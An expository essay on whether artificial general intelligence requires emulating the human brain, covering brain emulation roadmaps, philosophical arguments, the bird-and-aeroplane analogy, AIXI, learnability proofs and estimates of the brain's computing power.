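# Whether machine intelligence must copy the brain or can arrive by another route

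## What it means to copy the brain, and what the other routes are

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that can do most of the intellectual work people can do, although researchers dispute the exact definition. The human brain is the only certain example of general intelligence. Some people conclude that a machine must reproduce the brain's computation to match its abilities. Others think engineers can reach the same abilities with a very different design.

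Forecasts of AGI depend heavily on whether it requires copying the brain. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, lists three capabilities needed to make a copy: scanning the brain, interpreting the scans to build a software model, and running that very large model on a computer. If copying is the only route, AGI requires all three, and forecasters should watch microscopy, neuroscience and supercomputers. Otherwise, AGI could arrive while most of the brain remains unexplained, and it may have an unfamiliar mix of strengths and weaknesses. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats copying as a separate pathway with its own bottlenecks, so a stall or surge in today's AI methods need not shift its date by the same amount. Copying also has clearer milestones, because scanning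 resolution and simulation speed are easier to measure than general ability.

### Brains and artificial neural networks

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other neurons and, when these add up to enough, fires a brief electrical pulse, or spike. It passes the signal on at junctions called synapses, whose strengths change as the animal learns. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of neurons in the human brain at about 86 billion, with about 69 billion in the cerebellum, which takes up only a tenth of the brain's volume, and 16 billion in the cerebral cortex. Estimates of the number of synapses range from 10^14 to 10^15. In recordings from the human cortex and hippocampus, neurons typically average only 0.5 to 4 spikes a second at baseline, though some cortical neurons reach 10 to 20 or more during a task.

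The usual estimate of 86 billion neurons in the human brain is uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced it to four male brains and calculated that so small a sample supports an average anywhere from 73 to 99 billion. A later count of five female brains supports 61 to 73 billion. Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defends the usual figure against the complaint about sample size. The disagreement matters little for copying a brain, because the size of the model depends mostly on the number of synapses, which is uncertain by a factor of ten. Converting either number into computer operations per second requires further assumptions. The brain's power use is less disputed. Wang (2026), in *How does the brain do more with less energy?*, gives about 20 watts for perception, memory, thought and movement together.

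An artificial neural network is a program made of many simple units with adjustable connections, a general idea borrowed from the brain. Each unit takes in numbers x₁, x₂ and so on, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and passes the total through a simple function, so that its output is f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b), where b is a constant. The units in an ordinary network do not spike. Training finds good weights by repeatedly feeding the network examples, measuring the error in its output and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce that error. Running the network means giving it new input and computing an output, normally without changing the weights. A brain does not separate the two stages, because it learns while it works. Training takes a great deal of computation before the system is of any use, and each answer then takes more. Training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took over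 1,000 megawatt-hours, according to *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*. A brain drawing 20 watts would need about 5,700 years to use that much, though the comparison slightly favours the brain, since one training run serves every copy of the model. Developers also continue training after the main run, and Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026* describes this later refinement as a growing source of improvement.

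### What counts as a copy

To "copy" a brain can mean to simulate it or to emulate it. Sandberg and Bostrom use "simulation" for mimicking a system's outward results, and "emulation" for mimicking the internal causal dynamics that produce those results, at some suitable level of description. The second term comes from computing, where an emulator reproduces another machine's low-level functions so that, for example, a laptop can run the software of an old games console.

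They give a strict version too. Suppose a brain has a state x(t), takes in an input I and produces an output O(t), with

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t)).

A computer model has a state X(t), a rule F for moving from one state to the next, and a rule G for producing output. The model simulates the brain if, given nearly the same starting state and the same inputs, its outputs match the brain's within a tolerance. It emulates the brain if F is also the same as the brain's rule f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. A match that depends on a specially chosen G does not qualify. Taken literally, the definition is too strict, because even three neurons can form a chaotic system, and two chaotic systems with very slightly different starting points soon diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, under which the model's errors need only stay smaller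 than the brain's own noise.

Zanichelli and colleagues keep the distinction and illustrate it with a language model (a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text) trained on one person's diary. Such a model can learn the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent a plausible answer, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there is none. The diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain.

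This example concerns only fidelity to one person. A model could be a very poor copy of the diarist and still be very good at algebra. Sandberg and Bostrom's success criteria distinguish two kinds of emulation. A "species generic" emulation has the full range of typical human behaviour and learning capacity, while an "individual" emulation also keeps most of the memories and skills of the particular brain that was scanned. General intelligence requires only the species-generic kind.

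How much of the brain's detail an emulation must reproduce depends on what counts as a "suitable level". The 2008 roadmap lists eleven levels, from whole functional modules at the top, through spiking networks and the electrical behaviour of cell membranes, down to proteins, single molecules and quantum interactions. Coarser models need less computing power than finer ones but far more understanding of what each part does. In an informal poll at the workshop behind the roadmap, participants settled on levels 4 to 6, which run from spiking networks to the concentrations of chemicals inside cells. Nobody has since proved them right or wrong. Carboncopies, a nonprofit that promotes brain emulation, points out that the definition leaves a lot of room for interpretation, partly because what must be faithful depends on the builder's goal and partly because nobody yet knows how much of thinking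 depends on detailed physiology.

Zanichelli and colleagues grade brain models on seven scales: connectivity, share of the brain's neurons, cell types, plasticity (how far connections can change), accuracy of the individual neurons, chemical modulation and time resolution. They reserve "whole brain" for models with at least 90% of the neurons. They judge whether a model is an emulation separately from how accurate it is, so an inaccurate model can still count as an emulation. Elsewhere, "brain simulation" can mean any computer model of brain activity, including one with as many neurons as a brain but invented wiring.

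### The routes, from nearest the brain to furthest

The routes to AGI differ in how much of the design comes from measurements of real brains. Whole brain emulation relies on them most. Its main attraction is that, in principle, it requires little insight into intelligence. If the model includes all the brain's parts and the local rules by which they affect one another, intelligence should emerge when it runs, even if its builders can't explain it. Sandberg and Bostrom add that in practice the builders need some understanding, if only to know which data to collect.

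The main obstacle to copying the human brain is data. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the largest piece of human brain imaged finely enough to trace its synapses is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole, and the original release included only 104 fully checked neurons out of roughly 16,000 cells. Images of an entire human brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is 10^21 bytes). Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

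Work on smaller animals is further along. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a model of about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections, wired according to a real fly's connectome (a map of its neurons and their connections). The model exchanges signals every 15 milliseconds with a simulated body that has 87 joints. The virtual fly finds food, stops to groom off imaginary dust and eats. But only a few of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands out of a fly's brain steer the body, and separately trained controllers move the legs. Learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing. Eon warns against taking the result as proof that wiring alone is enough to reproduce a fly's behaviour. Carboncopies argues that a heavily pre-programmed body can hide weaknesses in a doubtful brain model, and Preserving Hope's *No, we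 haven’t uploaded a fly yet* notes that many fly neuroscientists had thought a true upload was decades away. By the definitions above, the lifelike walking is simulation, however the brain model is classified.

Other projects follow the brain less closely, borrowing only some of its mechanisms. *Creating Intelligence* (2026) recommends spiking neural networks, whose units communicate in pulses and can adjust their connections by local rules while running. It argues on engineering grounds that evolution has optimised brains for energy efficiency and continuous learning, which current AI lacks. *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* identifies the brain's recurrent wiring, in which signals loop back on themselves, as a possible source of energy savings.

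*A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes training otherwise ordinary AI models on recordings of human brain activity as well as on text and images. The paper distinguishes "structural" AGI, which replicates the brain's structure or finds an equivalent one and so acquires knowledge for itself, from "functional" AGI, which merely matches human performance across many tasks. According to the paper, brain recordings might bring existing models closer to functional AGI, although they only approximate what the brain is doing.

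Another route is to build learning systems with little biology in them. The leading systems of 2026 are of this kind. They are very large neural networks that get their abilities from data. Language models mostly pass information forward through layers and use self-attention to relate the parts of a text to one another, whereas a brain would rely on recurrent loops. On the scales that Zanichelli and colleagues use, a typical artificial network is at the "pure simulation" end for cell types, because it has only one, and for time, because it does not model it. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Come About?*, an essay from about 2017, Brin reports the view of Google's Peter Norvig that the name "cascaded non-linear feedback networks" would have described the same thing without the confusing reference to cells. He also gives the reply of the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel, that nobody would have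 built networks with many layers without the example of the visual and auditory cortex. Both can be right, since a machine can use an idea from the brain without being a model of one. *Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025) finds that the goal has also moved from perfect human emulation towards mastery of learning, reasoning and adaptation through scale and architecture.

Artificial evolution imitates the process that produced the brain, without copying any of the brain's structure. A computer generates many candidate programs, keeps the ones that do best, varies them and repeats. On a modest scale, this is a way to search for good solutions. Brin notes that evolving a general intelligence from scratch would need whole simulated environments full of competitors and vastly more computing than the alternatives. Evolution has produced general intelligence in nature, but only once.

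Hand-written programs, also known as symbolic AI or "good old-fashioned AI", are the furthest from the brain. People write the facts and rules, and the program searches through possible steps using rules of thumb. Such a program is based on people's own account of how they reason, which may have little to do with what their neurons do.

The ordering is rough because engineers can combine hand-written rules with learned networks. Sandberg and Bostrom also place "classic AI" at the coarsest of their eleven levels, so a symbolic program that mirrored the brain's modules could in theory count as a crude emulation.

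### Possible, cheaper, surprising

People who doubt that AI must copy the brain often treat three claims as one: that another route is possible, that it takes fewer resources or less time, and that AI reached this way will take people by surprise. The words "shortcut" and "back door" tend to blur these claims. Here, a shortcut is a way to reach an ability with less computation, or less knowledge of the brain, than copying the brain would take. A back door is the arrival of general intelligence through a project aimed at something else, such as predicting text. Both words have other technical meanings. In machine learning, a shortcut is often a misleading cue that a network relies on, such as the grass behind cows when it is recognising them. In computer security, a back door is a hidden way into a system, or a secret trigger planted in a model.

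According to Brin, the economist Robin Hanson argues in his 2016 book *The Age of Em* that every approach other than copying the brain will prove fruitless because intelligence is too complex to design. A single working general intelligence with a design unlike the brain's would be enough to refute this view, however much it cost to build.

Even if several routes are possible, they still have to be compared on the resources and time they need. Artificial evolution, for example, could work and still need the most resources of all. Progress on one route can also help another. Sandberg and Bostrom expected that a high-level understanding of the brain, if it came, could produce human-level AI before anyone completed an emulation. They also thought that partial success in emulation, such as an efficient model of the cortex's small circuits and learning rules, might give AI a general learning system.

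Whether machine intelligence comes as a surprise depends on what observers expect and what they are watching. Brin describes an "emergentist" route in which many "dumb" components combine and general intelligence appears in a system that nobody meant as a prototype for it. His candidate was high-frequency trading software, which firms develop in secret. That is a back door in the sense above, but copying the brain could also surprise people. Sandberg and Bostrom reasoned that if computing power were the last obstacle, emulations of ever larger animals would give years of warning. If the last obstacle were scanning resolution or interpreting the images, powerful enough computers would already exist, and a small project could go from simple animals to human brains before society had thought much about it.

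## Arguments that intelligence does or does not depend on the brain's design

Philosophers were arguing about whether intelligence depends on the brain's design decades before any machine was a serious candidate for intelligence. Much of the disagreement is about whether intelligence is a matter of what a system does or how it does it.

### Performance and physical makeup

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing proposed judging machines by performance. In his "imitation game", an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The game rests on the argument that people infer from one another's behaviour that they think, because nobody can inspect another mind directly. A machine could in principle behave the same way, so anyone who denies that it thinks needs some further reason. Turing did not accept a lack of likeness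 to the nervous system as such a reason. He noted that people made much of the fact that computers and nerves are both electrical, but that Charles Babbage's nineteenth-century design for a general-purpose computer was entirely mechanical and could in principle compute the same things as an electrical one. He also conceded that a machine might think in a way so unlike ours that it would lose the game.

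Ned Block replied in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) with an imaginary machine that stores every sensible conversation of a given length and looks up its next line. It would pass the Turing test, but Block thought it would have the intelligence of a toaster. Nobody will ever build one, because the table would need more entries than there are atoms in the universe. Still, the example suggests that intelligence depends partly on the inner process. It does not show that the process has to be the brain's, since the objection does not apply to any system that works out its answers instead of storing them all in advance.

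In the 1960s, Hilary Putnam argued that pain is a functional state, identified by its causes and effects, rather than a particular physical state of the brain. Mammals, reptiles and octopuses can all plausibly feel pain, but their brains are so different that they probably don't share a single physical state whenever they feel it. Philosophers use the term multiple realisability for the idea that one mental function can have many physical bases, perhaps including silicon. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues illustrate this idea with sorting. Many procedures can put a list in order, and brains, computers, water pipes or a group of people can carry them out, so they warn psychologists that behaviour alone cannot reveal the procedure behind it.

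William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale objected in *Multiple Realizability Revisited* (1999) that Putnam had described pain coarsely and brain states finely, which makes the brain states behind pain look more varied than they are. Neuroscientists routinely use one species' brain to map another's, which works only because the brains have a lot in common. This objection doesn't affect the sorting example, because we know exactly what sorting is, but nobody knows how finely to describe the functions that make up intelligence. If thinking depended on the chemistry inside cells, a machine would have to resemble a brain closely to think. Putnam's argument therefore allows for other routes to intelligence but doesn't establish how many there are.

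Some critics deny that thought is computation in the ordinary sense. Against Professional Philosophy's *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025) cites an argument by J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose based on Gödel's incompleteness theorems. Any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic has a true statement that it cannot prove. Lucas and Penrose argue that human mathematicians can see that the statement is true, so human minds are not such systems. The usual reply is that mathematicians can see this only if they know the system is consistent, and nobody has shown that people know this about whatever system might describe their own reasoning. Guerzhoy's *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) points out that Penrose allows thought to be some kind of computational process, but not one that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a digital computer,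 could carry out. If Penrose is right, a digital emulation of the brain would fail along with every other program, so his argument does not support the view that machine intelligence must copy the brain.

### Skill, bodies and understanding

Hubert Dreyfus, in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), attacked the assumption that intelligent behaviour consists of following rules. He argued that skilled people mostly respond to a situation as a whole. A rule needs interpreting before anyone can apply it, and if that takes another rule, the second rule needs interpreting too. This regress can end only in background know-how that is not itself a set of rules. People acquire such know-how by having bodies, needs and a culture. Dreyfus concluded that a bodiless program made of explicit facts and rules would never have this know-how.

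Dreyfus's argument was a good one against the symbolic programs of the time, which did struggle with common sense. It has less force against neural networks, which learn from examples rather than from rules someone wrote down. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), Dreyfus and his brother Stuart were more hopeful about networks, but suspected that a network would generalise as people do only if it shared the brain's size, architecture and initial connections. That is close to an argument for copying the brain, but only if the machine must generalise as people do. A machine that generalises differently could still do most intellectual work, with odd failures where a person would have no trouble. Only experiments can settle how much of the human background a machine can pick up from text, which embodied people wrote.

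Bruiger (2018), in *Should Machines Be Tools or Tool-Users?*, makes the stronger claim that a mind is an organ of an evolved body and cannot be extracted as software. He argues that the brain mostly runs the body and devotes little of its activity to formal reasoning. In his view, embodiment is a history of relations with an environment that develops through natural selection, so adding sensors and motors to a program does not provide it. If he is right, this counts against emulation at least as much as against ordinary engineering. Bruiger accepts this, and doubts that anyone could model a brain completely enough to recreate all its functions. He also distinguishes tools, which serve their makers' purposes, from organisms, which have their own. A machine might therefore do a great deal of intellectual work without having a mind in his sense, although he questions whether a mere tool could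 have the full range of abilities that AGI's supporters want.

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), John Searle presents the Chinese room thought experiment. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. People pass in questions, and by following the rules he passes out answers as good as a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. Searle later argued in a short proof that programs consist only of rules for handling symbols, that minds have meanings, and that handling symbols is not enough to produce meanings, so running a program is not enough to produce a mind.

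Many critics reply that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole room understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do everything in his head, and he still wouldn't understand a word. People's intuitions about this remain divided. Another objection, more relevant to whether machines must copy the brain, is that the program could simulate every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle replied by imagining a man who opens and closes valves in a vast system of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse, and said that nothing there understands Chinese either. His argument therefore applies as much to whole brain emulation in software as to a language model. He held that understanding requires the brain's causal powers, and he thought a computer model of the brain lacks them, just as a model of a rainstorm can't get anyone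 wet. But because his example assumes that the room gives perfect answers, his argument gives no reason to think AGI is impossible, if AGI means a machine that can do most intellectual work.

### Birds and aeroplanes

The most popular argument that machine intelligence need not copy the brain is an analogy with flight. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* observes that artificial flight succeeded when the Wright brothers and others stopped imitating birds and studied aerodynamics. On this argument, AI researchers should likewise look for the principles of intelligence instead of duplicating the brain.

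The comparison with flight supports borrowing selectively from nature at least as well as it supports ignoring nature. *Brains, Planes, Blimps, and Algorithms* points out that the Wright brothers spent a lot of time studying birds, used simple models of lift to explain how birds stay up, and then tested the models in a wind tunnel. They copied the wing but not the feathers or the flapping.

Kokotajlo, in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), uses the history of flight to attack the argument that powerful AI must be far off because the brain has some property X that seems important to how it works and nobody knows how to give X to a machine. In the 1890s, the same reasoning would have implied that aeroplanes were far off, because nobody could explain how birds soared for hours without flapping or how they kept their balance in the air. Aeroplanes never needed a bird's energy efficiency,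 and flight control turned out to be easier than it looked. Kokotajlo guessed that the real obstacle had been engine power relative to weight. He and a research assistant then collected figures for historical engines and found that powered flight arrived at about the time engines matched bird muscle on this measure. He thinks the progress of engines determined the decade in which the aeroplane was invented, while insight and experiment determined who invented it.

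The data have gaps because the weight or power of many engines could not be found. Hindsight is also a problem, since the decisive quantity is easy to pick out once the invention exists. Kokotajlo himself calls the case weak evidence about AI, and would like to consider other inventions with counterparts in nature before deciding whether flight is typical.

His other argument, which does not depend on the engine data, is that evolution worked under limits that engineers do not share. A brain ten times as large would use ten times the energy, slow the animal down and have trouble getting through the birth canal. A childhood ten times as long would give predators and accidents more time to kill the animal. Evolution was also testing millions of individuals over millions of generations anyway, so it could search for intricate solutions. It would therefore have produced compact, intricate brains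 full of instincts even if a much larger and simpler network could do the same work. The brain's complexity is then almost no evidence of how complex an intelligent machine has to be. Eliezer Yudkowsky goes further and rejects biological quantities as a guide to when AI will arrive.

To counter this, an opponent must show both that some property of the brain is necessary for AGI and that engineers will not find it soon. Kokotajlo himself sketched such a case, based on the ability to learn from little data. Managing a company or leading an army offers few examples to learn from, and mistakes have serious consequences, so a slow learner could never become good at it. If this ability improves too slowly as networks grow, and decades of research have not closed the gap with the brain, more computing power will not close it soon. He thought the argument's form was good, but he had not checked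 its premises and suspected some were false.

Another objection to the aeroplane comparison is that the physics of flight was known, whereas there is no equivalent theory of intelligence. Genetic Literacy Project's *The human brain may not be such a great model* (2020) says computer scientists and neuroscientists are looking for a universal theory of intelligence but have a "muddle of details" instead. It accepts that AI may not need to mimic the brain, but says biology will probably still be the fastest way to learn the principles. The objection overstates what the Wrights knew. They found the published tables of lift unreliable and made their own measurements, and Ludwig Prandtl's theory of lift on a real wing appeared only in 1918, fifteen years after their first powered flight. They did have a clear measure of success, because a balance in a wind tunnel gives a wing's lift in units that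 everybody accepts, whereas researchers still dispute what a test of general intelligence should contain.

### A definition with no brain in it

Marcus Hutter's AIXI, which he introduced in 2000, is an attempt to supply the missing theory. It is a mathematical description of an ideal agent. At each step the agent takes an action a, then receives an observation o and a reward r, which is a number. It does not know how its environment works, so it considers every computer program q that could be generating what it perceives. At step k, with its last step at m, it chooses

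aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) (rₖ + … + rₘ) · W

where W is the sum of 2^(−ℓ(q)) over every program q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ.

U is a universal computer, one that can run any program, and ℓ(q) is the length of program q in bits. The condition under W picks out the programs that would produce exactly this series of observations and rewards in response to these actions. Each program has weight 2^−ℓ(q), so a program one bit shorter counts twice as much. This makes precise the old advice to prefer simple explanations. In the rest of the formula, the agent plans by adding up the rewards in each possible future, weighting each future by W, and taking the action with the highest total. It assumes that it will also choose well at every later step.

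*Universal Intelligence* (2007), by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, defines intelligence as the reward an agent can achieve across all computable environments, with simple environments counting for more. The definition does not refer to neurons or any other mechanism. If one accepts this definition, general intelligence is a matter of choosing well in many environments, and a brain is one way of coming closer to it.

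No computer can run AIXI. Calculating W requires determining which of infinitely many programs ever produce the right output, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can decide such questions. Hutter also described a computable version that considers only programs up to a length l and runs each for a time t. The work at each step grows roughly as t × 2^l, and for programs of 1,000 bits, 2^l is about 10^301. Brin remarks that the theory seems relevant only on "truly cosmic scales". Joel Veness and colleagues built a much reduced approximation in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2011). It learned simplified poker and a version of Pac-Man without being given the rules, but this is far from general intelligence.

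The definition also depends heavily on the choice of U, and the theory gives no guidance on how to choose it. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that an unlucky choice can leave the agent so convinced of a false view of the world that it never explores enough to correct it. AIXI shows that general intelligence can be defined without mentioning a brain, but it doesn't show which machines of practical size come close to meeting the definition. It is quite possible that only brain-like ones do.

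### Present neural networks and a claimed proof

*The AI Race* (Sublime, 2024) argues that neural networks, the kind of machine engineers now build, are a poor basis for AGI. Their input and output formats are fixed, and changing the architecture means training again from scratch. Training uses the derivative of an objective to adjust each weight, and many worthwhile goals have no obvious differentiable objective. Neural networks also need enormous amounts of data and cannot take in hard symbolic rules. One of Sublime's examples is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, which beat top players but could at first play only one of the game's three races, and only on familiar maps.

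These points vary in strength. A fixed format matters little when the format is text, because text can express questions about nearly anything and instructions to other programs. Training does not always require a goal with a derivative, since reinforcement learning needs only a score. Sublime himself describes a system that learned this way, AlphaGo Zero, which mastered Go by playing against itself. Retraining is expensive, but developers do it routinely and can avoid some of it. In 2022, for example, DeepMind built Flamingo by adding vision to an existing language model and training only new layers around it. The need for data is the most serious objection, and Sublime was right that the systems he examined learned far less from each example than people do. He also argues that repeated self-training must level off for any fixed network, but he assumes this rather than deriving it, and developers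 keep enlarging their networks. Single systems now cover much of what he treated as three separate families of AI. Even if he were right about neural networks, other routes would remain that use neither neural networks nor a copy of the brain.

Van Rooij and colleagues make the most ambitious claim, a mathematical proof that learning human-like behaviour from data is intractable. A problem is intractable if the resources needed to solve it grow so fast with its size that large cases are hopeless in practice. They grant that thought is computation, then imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many samples as she likes from a distribution D. Each sample pairs a situation s with something a person might do in it. Her data contain no errors, she may use any learning method, present or future, and a suitable program certainly exists. Her task is to find a program A, no longer than some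 limit K, such that

Pr(A(s) ∈ Bₛ) ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, Bₛ is the set of behaviours people might show in situation s, and n is the length of the situation's description. The fraction is the success rate of blind guessing. The program only has to beat that rate by a margin ε(n) that does not shrink too quickly as n grows, and Dr. Ingenia need not find such a program every time.

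The proof works by contradiction. It uses Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem in which one receives samples from a distribution and a promise that either some short, efficient program predicts the answers perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling these cases apart is intractable. If Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method, one could feed it the samples, test the resulting program on fresh ones, and repeat this several times. If any of the programs beat chance, the first case holds, and otherwise the second. That would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible under standard assumptions, so the fast learning method cannot exist. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the near future is at best a "decoy" that will look human only until somebody tests it rigorously.

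Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out a flaw in how the proof uses D. D starts out as the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof it stands for any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. The proof shows that no method can learn all such distributions, which computer scientists already knew. Some of them involve cryptographic scrambling that nobody could undo from examples, whereas human behaviour has a great deal of structure. A person's chess moves, for instance, nearly always obey the rules. Guerzhoy adds that if one replaced "human behaviour" with "labels for photographs", the same steps would prove that no program can learn to classify the pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection, which programs have done well since 2012. The same steps would also rule out learning to tell bright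 pictures from dark ones.

Guerzhoy doubts that the proof can be repaired by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm, including the unlearnable ones, so human behaviour must contain hard cases. Working memory is small, so people do long calculations on paper, and if the data include the written steps, learning becomes much easier. The theorem also describes what happens as situations grow without limit, so it rules out nothing at any particular size. At the lengths of ordinary conversation, a language model that often gives a sensible reply already does far better than random strings of letters.

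Guerzhoy does not claim the opposite result. Whether a system can learn a task depends on its inductive biases, its built-in tendencies to try some patterns before others, and he accepts that people may never find the right ones for AGI. If evolution gave the brain biases that nobody can discover in any other way, engineers would have to copy at least those. Dr. Ingenia also never receives a brain scan, so even a repaired proof would not rule out emulation.

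### What our own evolution can tell us

In his 2026 paper, Guerzhoy argues that the existence of people counts against the claim that human-like intelligence is intractable to produce. A physical process on Earth produced creatures with human language. If producing them is intractable for any physical process, then either the standard assumption that P ≠ NP is false or something exponentially unlikely happened here. He finds it easier to doubt the assumption than to believe that something so unlikely happened. These are not quite the only options, because evolution had to succeed only once, for one size of problem, and had a whole planet and billions of years to do it. Still, anyone who says that intelligence is practically impossible to produce has to explain how evolution produced it.

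David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), gives two separate arguments that there will be AI within centuries unless something such as a catastrophe or a deliberate ban prevents it. The emulation argument is that the brain is a machine, that we will be able to emulate it within centuries, and that the emulation would be an AI. The evolution argument, which does not involve emulation, is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too, and much faster. Either argument could fail without undermining the other. The evolution argument would be unaffected if scanning a brain in enough detail proved impossible, and a scanner could still copy the brain even if evolution had needed extraordinary luck to produce it.

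Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom's *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) considers the role of luck in the evolution of intelligence. Intelligent life might arise on one suitable planet in a thousand, or on only one in 10^15. In a large enough universe, some intelligent observers will exist either way, and all of them will find that evolution produced intelligence on their planet. We therefore cannot infer which rate is correct from the fact that evolution produced us. This is an observation selection effect, like judging how risky a voyage is by asking only the sailors who came back.

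The size of the effect depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. On one view, we should treat ourselves as a random draw from the observers who actually exist, which makes the evidence neutral, as above. On another, we should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist, so the easy hypothesis gains by a factor of 10^12 in this example. Shulman and Bostrom leave the question open, but conclude that selection effects weaken the evolution argument and do not defeat it.

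Evidence from other clever animals is less affected by this problem, because we could have existed without them. New Caledonian crows make hooked tools from twigs. Octopuses open jars and carry coconut shells for shelter. The last common ancestor of crows and humans lived about 320 million years ago, and crows have no layered cortex like ours. The common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived more than 500 million years ago and probably had only a simple nervous system. An octopus has roughly 500 million neurons, more than half of them in its arms. If complex behaviour arose separately in nervous systems this different, the evolutionary steps after these lineages split were probably not extremely hard, and complex behaviour does not require one particular large-scale layout.

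This evidence has limits. All these animals think with neurons and synapses inherited from common ancestors, so they provide no evidence about silicon or about how hard it was for neurons to evolve. None of them has general intelligence of the human kind. Their brain designs may also differ less than they appear to. Martin Stacho and colleagues reported in *A cortex-like canonical circuit in the avian forebrain* (2020) that the fibres in pigeon and owl forebrains form a grid much like the one in mammals' cortex. Birds may have inherited this pattern, or it may have evolved again because it works well, in which case engineers might benefit from copying it.

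Together, these arguments make a good case that intelligence without a copied brain is possible, and none of them rules it out. They don't estimate how much computation it would take or when it would arrive. AIXI, the clearest example of general intelligence without a brain, would take infinite computation, and Chalmers's conclusion would fit an arrival next year or in three hundred years. Kokotajlo could put a rough date on flight only because people could measure the power of engines and bird muscles in the same units. Doing the same for AI requires measuring how much computing a brain does, and some reason to think that this is the quantity that matters.

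## Estimates of the brain's computing power compared with supercomputers

Engineers usually measure a computer's speed in FLOP/s, the number of floating-point operations it performs each second. A floating-point operation is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. The fastest supercomputers of 2026 reach one or two exaflops, where an exaflop is 10^18 FLOP/s. Brains don't do this kind of arithmetic, so a FLOP/s figure for a brain is an estimate of how fast a computer would have to be to match it. The estimate depends heavily on whether the computer has to match only what the brain can do or also how it does it.

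Joseph Carlsmith of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy made the most thorough estimate in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task that a human brain can, given the right software. He consulted more than 30 experts, tried four methods, and concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. These probabilities are personal judgements. Carlsmith trained as a philosopher, neuroscientists have no consensus on the question, and he warned that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures.

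### Counting the signals between neurons

Carlsmith gave most weight to the "mechanistic method", which adds up the arithmetic needed to model the brain's working parts. Simulating everything in a cell would take an enormous amount of computation, but the model only has to reproduce the signals the cell sends to others, because processes inside the cell can affect behaviour only through those signals. He divides the total into ordinary signalling between neurons, learning, and all other signalling.

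For ordinary signalling, he starts with the spikes that arrive at synapses:

10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spike a second = 10^13 to 10^15 arrivals a second

10^13 to 10^15 arrivals a second × 1 to 100 FLOP each = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s

The low figure of one FLOP comes from a simple picture of a synapse. An arriving spike raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving neuron by an amount that depends on the synapse's strength, and a computer can represent that with one addition. The high figure of 100 allows for complications. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar, for example, assigned 40 FLOP to the way a synapse's effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds. Synapses are also unreliable, and often release no chemical signal when a spike arrives. Carlsmith guessed that a computer could imitate this with random numbers and little computation, but the neuroscientist Erik De Schutter told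 him it was an open question whether the brain uses the randomness in more complicated ways.

Many earlier estimates assumed 10 or even 100 spikes a second. Carlsmith uses a lower rate, mainly because of how much energy spikes take. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes a second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. The recordings mentioned earlier, with averages of 0.5 to 4, suggest a somewhat higher rate, but electrodes tend to pick up neurons that fire often and miss those that rarely fire. If the true average were 10, the top of the range would rise to 10^18.

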